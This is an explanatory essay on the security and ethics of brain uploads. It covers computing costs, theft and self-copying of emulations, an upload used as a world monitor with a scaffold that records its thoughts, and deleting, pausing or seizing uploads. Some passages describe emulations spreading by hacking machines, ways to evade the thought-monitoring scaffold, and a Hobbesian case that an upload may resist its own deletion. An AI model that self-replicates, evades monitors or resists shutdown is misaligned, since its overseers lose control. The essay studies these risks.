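Nobody is close to emulating a human brain. In 1986, biologists mapped the wiring of a roundworm's 302 neurons, but they still can't fully reproduce the animal in software. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, simulated many possible histories of the technology and found a significant chance that it would arrive before 2064, if it is feasible at all. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* says the technology is probably several decades or centuries away.

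In 2008 Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that running an uploaded person would take 10¹⁸ operations per second if the model captured only when each neuron fires, and 10²² if it also captured the electrical behaviour inside each cell. A leading AI chip of the early 2020s performs about 10¹⁵, so running one person would take between a thousand and ten million chips. The examples below assume 20,000 chips, which would draw nearly 30 megawatts and cost about $40,000 an hour to rent.

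### Why the danger turns on stolen computing time

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) asked whether emulation would have predictable features that could make it catastrophic, and whether policy could make it safer. Much of their answer depends on computer security. Anyone who has an emulation can copy it like any other program, so the size of an emulated workforce or army depends on how much computing power its owner controls.

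If owners can enforce property rights in computing time, a group that wants more emulations has to buy or rent more machines, so it can grow only as fast as its budget allows and others have time to respond. Eckersley and Sandberg consider emulation comparatively safe in that case. If computing time is easy to steal, the group can use its emulations to break into other people's machines and run copies there that break into still more. They think emulation would then be more likely to destabilise relations between states. One of their scenarios is called "The Attacker Always Wins", according to *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a thread on a science fiction forum.

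A simple model shows why security matters so much. Suppose each copy steals enough computing in a week to run *a* more copies, and defenders then recover a share *d* of the attacker's machines. Each week the number of copies is multiplied by

(1 + *a*)(1 − *d*)

A moderate difference in security determines whether the attack grows or shrinks. If *a* is 1 and defenders recover 30% of the machines, the factor is 1.4, and ten copies become about 290 in ten weeks. If they recover 60%, the factor is 0.8, and only one copy is left after ten weeks.

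The runaway theft in the model would probably not happen with the first emulations. Criminals steal computing time today, as the Emotet botnet showed, but an emulation that needs 20,000 closely connected chips can't run on scattered office computers, and a data-centre owner would notice the loss of that many chips. If the number of chips needed halved every two years, an emulation would fit on one chip after about 29 years.

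This supports another of Eckersley and Sandberg's conclusions, that emulation is safer if it happens sooner, because slower computers would make its impact more gradual. That argument has weakened since 2014 because AI companies have built sites with hundreds of thousands of chips, and the first group to emulate a brain might be able to rent or steal plenty of hardware.

Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest, more tentatively, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. A larger starting population would presumably make it harder for one person's copies to dominate. Scanning early would also limit what a thief could do with a stolen emulation, because someone who doesn't understand a brain can copy it but will struggle to edit it.

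Eckersley and Sandberg's advice on openness also depends on security. If the computers that run emulations can be kept secure, publishing the technology seems to make it safer, because many groups could reach it at about the same time and outsiders could look for flaws in the software. If computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure, openness may be more dangerous, because it also gives the tools to everyone who can steal machines to run them on. Eckersley and Sandberg pointed to some arguments that computers can be secured, and tentatively recommended open scientific methods and open-source software.

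The evidence since then is mixed. The seL4 project supports the hopeful case, but the flaw in OpenBSD lasted 27 years even though anyone can read the code. In notes published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2015), Eckersley himself stressed how hard it is to guarantee secure behaviour. He expected that attackers might manipulate an AI component of a security system much as they now deceive its human staff. A participant in the forum thread objected that non-human AI would probably come first, which now looks very likely, and that it would find it fairly easy to hack or enslave an upload.

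Developers can publish the program that runs an emulation, along with its security code, without publishing the file that contains a particular person. The case for openness is reasonable for the software but very weak for the file.

### What a thief would gain

Suppose Dunmore hosts an emulation of Ruth, an invented former head of security at a bank. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) forecasts a world full of emulations, or "ems". He writes that most ems would fear being stolen, because theft could lead to torture, slavery, exposed secrets and lost investments.

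Hanson thinks there would be little profit in enslaving ems (uploaded people). He expects competition between copies to push nearly all wages to within about four times the cost of running an em. If an em cost $1 an hour to run, the wage would be at most about $4, so a slave owner would save at most about $3. The economist Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib (2016) that pure self-interest could still lead to slavery if neither law nor morality prevented it. He thought owners would choose docile people to copy. They could also threaten a few dozen copies with death to find out how hard an em can work, then use the results against the rest.

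Hanson's reassurance applies only once ems are common. While Ruth costs $40,000 an hour to run, hardly any job would pay enough to make stealing her profitable. The dangerous period comes in between, after running costs have fallen but before wages have. If Ruth cost $1 an hour to run and people with her skills still earned $50, a thief would make a profit of $49 an hour on each stolen copy and could run thousands.

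Secrets are valuable much earlier. Running Ruth for a day would cost about $960,000, which a hostile state might pay for the passwords of a large bank. The thief can also question her, restore the original file so that she remembers none of it, and try again with a different story. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success.

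*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) illustrates how effective control over an uploaded person's memories and surroundings could be. In its example, a respectable company tests an emulation called Emma by making her believe that she has escaped, then erases her memory. The company finds that she does many office tasks best when she thinks she has just woken from a nap after a nice holiday. A thief could deceive Ruth in a similar way, by waking her in a simulation of her old office and asking her to log in.

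The company also changes Emma's goals by adjusting her simulated neurons, until her new values feel authentic to her. If a thief did this to Ruth and returned her, Dunmore would have trouble noticing. Fingerprints help less than they do with a finished model, because Ruth's file changes whenever she learns something. Dunmore can take fingerprints of her saved copies and sign a record of each change while she runs, but it can't tell from a fingerprint whether a change in her views was her own or the result of tampering.

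### How far size protects an upload

To steal an uploaded person, a thief first has to get the file out. Alexey Turchin expects an upload to take up 10¹⁵ bytes (one petabyte), 500 times the size of Dunmore's weights file. Copying it would take about 93 days at 1 gigabit per second (8 × 10¹⁵ bits at 10⁹ bits per second), and about 250 years at Dunmore's limit of 1 megabit per second.

This protects well against a distant hacker but not against someone in the building. The largest solid-state drives hold more than 100 terabytes each, so Ruth would fit on ten of them, which could be carried in a backpack. The 93-day estimate also assumes an ordinary line, and copying her over a 100-gigabit link of the kind that connects data centres would take 22 hours.

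A thief might also be able to compress the file. If it shrank 14-fold, as a language model did in the study described earlier, 93 days would become about a week. Nobody knows whether it could shrink that much, because nobody knows which details of a brain matter. Turchin's figure is itself a rough guess. A thief who only wants passwords might accept a copy of Ruth too damaged to live a normal life.

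At first, the hardware needed to run Ruth would protect her better than the size of her file, because few thieves have 20,000 chips. But a thief can keep the file until chips are cheap, and the person who wakes up in 30 years will be the Ruth of today, with the same memories and attachments. Backups increase the risk because each copy is a potential hostage, and Hanson thinks ems could afford to save one at least every five minutes of their own time.

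### An upload that polices the world

In the working draft *First human upload as AI Nanny*, Turchin proposes using an uploaded human as a form of AI police. He assumes that nobody can make a self-improving superintelligence safe, so something has to prevent anyone from building one. The upload would run as the operating system of most of the world's computers and watch for dangerous AI projects and terrorists. A great many people would want to steal or destroy it.

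He gives several reasons for choosing a human. An upload has human values from the start and can't easily improve itself, because its internal structure is too complicated to hold in its own working memory. Its intelligence stays at a human level even if it runs fast, so a group of people can follow its reasoning. The candidate would train for years in science and moral philosophy, and would have to accept that many copies of them will exist and be restarted often. Doctors would then end the candidate's biological life and scan the brain.

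Ordinary AI programs, which Turchin calls a scaffold, would surround the upload. They would record its thoughts, regulate its emotions, reward useful behaviour, detect mental illness, and prevent "unauthorized access and copying". After testing, further measures would make it harder to work out how the system works.

The scaffold is also the best target, because it already does much of what a kidnapper would want to do to Ruth. An attacker who captured it could control the upload without copying anything. The record of the upload's thoughts is another secret to guard. Turchin says the upload couldn't hide its thoughts, because they take the form of an inner dialogue, but people also plan and feel without words. A system on most of the world's computers also gives thieves an enormous number of places to attack. A state that stole a copy could test secret projects on it until it found one that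 the copy failed to notice.

Other states would have a strong reason to attack. In the earlier model of a preventive strike, the rival was unsure whether the project would bring it disaster. Here, the project's whole purpose is to stop other countries' most advanced AI, so a government that regards this as a disaster will be almost certain that the project would bring one. If the model's other numbers stay the same, a strike would be worthwhile unless hardening reduced its chance of success below 20%. If 20 governments each had an independent 2% chance of attacking in a given year, the chance of at least one attack would be 33%.

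Turchin prefers a council of different minds to a single "AI-president". With a council, corrupting one mind would do less harm, and rivals might feel safer if some members were their own citizens. He says the upload could be turned off but doesn't say who would have the authority to do it. He notes that most people would rather not be switched off once they have finished a task, and that an upload might feel like a prisoner or a slave. He raises the ethical objection to enslaving a human being but doesn't answer it.

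### Crowded into a few cities

Hanson expects ems to gather in a few dense cities because distance delays conversation. For an em that thinks 1,000 times faster than a human, a delay of a tenth of a millisecond feels like a tenth of a second. Light can make a round trip of 30 kilometres in that time, so two such ems can talk comfortably in virtual reality only if they are within 15 kilometres of each other.

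Scientific American concludes that a few big bombs could kill the whole population. The arithmetic roughly supports this. A 100-kiloton bomb would wreck about a sixth of a circle 15 kilometres across, and one or two one-megaton bombs would wreck most of it. Attackers could use less firepower if they hit the cooling pipes, which Hanson thinks would take up about half of an em city. He thinks big cities would mean fewer small wars but more big ones.

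Distant backups would allow ems killed in an attack to be restored, but they protect fast minds much less well than slow ones. If a city sends its backups away once a day, a human-speed em who dies in an attack loses up to a day of memories. An em running 1,000 times faster loses up to 1,000 days, or 2.7 years. Dunmore could reduce that loss to about 17 hours by sending only the changes every minute, but this would require a very fast line out of the building, which the limit on outgoing data is meant to prevent.

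### Pausing, deleting and killing

How bad it is to stop an upload depends on whether it is a person. Sandberg recommends caution. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, argues that people should assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original, and treat it accordingly. On that view, an order to halt Ruth needs the sort of justification that an order to detain a human does. The consequences vary with the kind of stop:

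| Action | What Ruth loses | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pause her | Time that passes without her | Yes, as long as somebody keeps the file and a way to run it |
| Delete one copy and keep an older one | Everything since that copy was saved | No |
| Delete the last copy | Her life | No |

A pause can harm Ruth even though it doesn't hurt and she wouldn't notice it until she woke. If she were paused for a week, she would miss a week with her children. If her friends were ems running 1,000 times faster than humans, they would be 19 years older when she came back from that week. A pause that nobody ends is no different for her from death, so an order to pause her should set a date for review and specify who pays to store her. Ruth can't appeal while she is paused, so the court should appoint someone to appeal for her.

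Writers disagree more about deleting one copy among several. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that if other copies exist, people can restore the deleted one, so deleting it seems "at worst like property damage". This is persuasive for two identical files, but two copies of Ruth start to have different experiences as soon as they run separately. If one of them has fallen in love since the last backup, restoring the backup doesn't bring back that version of her.

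Hanson expects most ems, or uploaded minds, to be temporary copies, made for a short task and deleted when it is done. He thinks they would accept deletion, regarding it as choosing not to remember part of their life. "When life is cheap, death can be cheap as well," he says in Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*. But he also expects competition to favour people who think this way, since employers would make few copies of anyone who objected. Because the ems' acceptance would reflect this selection, it would be only weak evidence that deletion does them no harm.

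The disagreement is about what makes someone the same person over time. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies and brains for future revival, describes two positions. One is that identity can branch, which suggests that each copy is a full continuation of the original. The other is that identity consists mainly of memories, so deleting a branch may be permissible if its memories survive elsewhere. Asking the emulation won't settle the question because, as one respondent pointed out, a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about uploading would, by definition, stay enthusiastic.

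*Replication Ethics* (2017), by the physicist Adrian Kent, considers how much ethical weight emulations and their replicas should carry. Suppose Dunmore runs 100 identical copies of Ruth. If each copy counts fully, deleting 99 of them is as bad as killing 99 people, but if only distinct minds count, it does no harm. The second view also implies that torturing 99 identical copies is no worse than torturing one. A more plausible view is that suffering counts in every copy, but losing a duplicate matters less than losing the only copy.

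Nearly everyone who thinks uploads are people would call deleting the last copy killing, so a court in a country without the death penalty should have no power to order it. An upload could also die by accident if Dunmore lost the key to the last encrypted backup, or went bankrupt and sold the drives. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) asks whether it would be ethical to terminate an emulation that stops work on its project because it no longer sees the project's value. An employer who killed a human worker for that reason would be committing murder. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg says that early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations, and that researchers might then have a duty to care for them and be forbidden to switch them off.

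Critics disagree about whether Sandberg is too cautious or not cautious enough. Caplan complains on Econlib that Hanson's whole analysis tacitly assumes ems are as human as anyone else, and Scientific American warns that they might not be conscious at all. If they aren't, protecting them could get people killed when a dangerous emulation has to be stopped. By contrast, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger thinks nobody should create software that can suffer, according to Gizmodo. Bradley and Saad see a strong presumption against creating such minds until people have resolved the ethical problems, though they don't say ethical treatment is impossible.

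An official who has to act before philosophers agree on whether Ruth is conscious can pause her and keep the file. Pausing her stops whatever she was doing as quickly as deleting her would. Even if there is only a 10% chance that she is conscious, deleting her carries a 10% chance of killing someone, while a petabyte of storage costs tens of thousands of dollars.

### Seizing a person as evidence

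Police might seize Ruth because she committed a crime, witnessed one, or happens to be on a server they are searching. No country's law recognises an upload as a person, so today the police would be seizing data. In *Your Mind*, a talk at a hackers' conference, Rad and Arlen (2009) pointed out that American law protected stored data less than data in transit, and people's belongings less than their bodies. An upload would get the weaker protection in both cases. They argued that a program that represents someone's thoughts should have the same protection as that person's mind.

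Courts have moved partly in that direction. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that police generally need a warrant to search an arrested person's phone, and in 2018 that they generally need one to get extended records of a phone's location, but police with a warrant could still take Ruth.

Investigators usually copy a disk and examine the copy, to keep the original intact. If they did this to Ruth, they would create a second Ruth and hold her as evidence. Running the copy would amount to detaining and questioning her, so she should have a lawyer and the right to remain silent. Investigators might instead read the copy's memories without running her. The US Constitution forbids the government to force people to testify against themselves, but the Supreme Court decided in 1966 that this doesn't cover a blood sample. A court would have to decide whether reading a memory from a file is more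 like forcing someone to testify or taking a blood sample.

Hanson describes a way to search private data without exposing all of it. An uploaded police officer makes a copy of himself, which examines the data in a sealed computer, reports only whether it found a violation, and is then deleted. This would protect Ruth's privacy well, but the copy deleted after each search would also be an uploaded person.

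If several copies of Ruth exist and one commits fraud, the others may be innocent, though they will all remember planning it if she did so before the copying. An arrest order that names only "Ruth" doesn't make clear which copies Dunmore must halt. It should identify each running instance to be halted and specify whether Dunmore may start another from a backup.

### Self-defence and erasure

If Ruth is a person, she presumably has a right to defend herself against a thief. The law in most countries allows reasonable force against an unlawful attack, but not against a lawful arrest. Ruth could therefore block an intruder's connection, lock her files and call the police. She wouldn't be allowed to wreck a hospital's computer just because the attack seemed to come from there, or to avoid a lawful pause by sending a copy of herself abroad.

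By Thomas Hobbes's reasoning, Ruth may resist the deletion of her last copy even after a fair trial. Hobbes defended almost unlimited government, but he wrote in 1651 that a promise not to resist being killed is void, because nobody can give up the right to defend their own life. Officials who want Ruth to cooperate with a stop should therefore make sure it can only be a pause. She would still need proof that the order was genuine and that the people holding her file would keep it safe.

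Dunmore could also have Ruth erased automatically when someone steals the machine she is on. If another recent copy is safe, this seems to protect her, because she loses only a few minutes or days of memories and the captured copy is spared torture. If no other copy exists, erasing her kills her, even if the person who set it up calls it mercy. Only Ruth can decide whether she would rather die than be captured. Hanson expects ems usually to have a right to suicide, but that right doesn't let anyone else make the decision for her. Dunmore also has a conflict of interest, since erasing Ruth protects its own secrets.

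False alarms make automatic erasure worse. Most of Dunmore's alarms are false, so most erasures would destroy a copy that nobody was stealing.

Sealing is usually better than erasing. The machine saves Ruth's current state in encrypted form and then, as with a captured model, deletes only its own copy of the key. This pauses Ruth. Sealing fails if the thief cuts the power before the machine has saved her, or if he keeps the file until someone can break the encryption.

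A person who dreads that possibility might reasonably ask for erasure anyway, provided that two people first confirm the theft and that another copy is safe. Dunmore should get her decision in writing while nobody is threatening her, and ask again every year. It should ask each copy separately, because copies that have lived apart may disagree.
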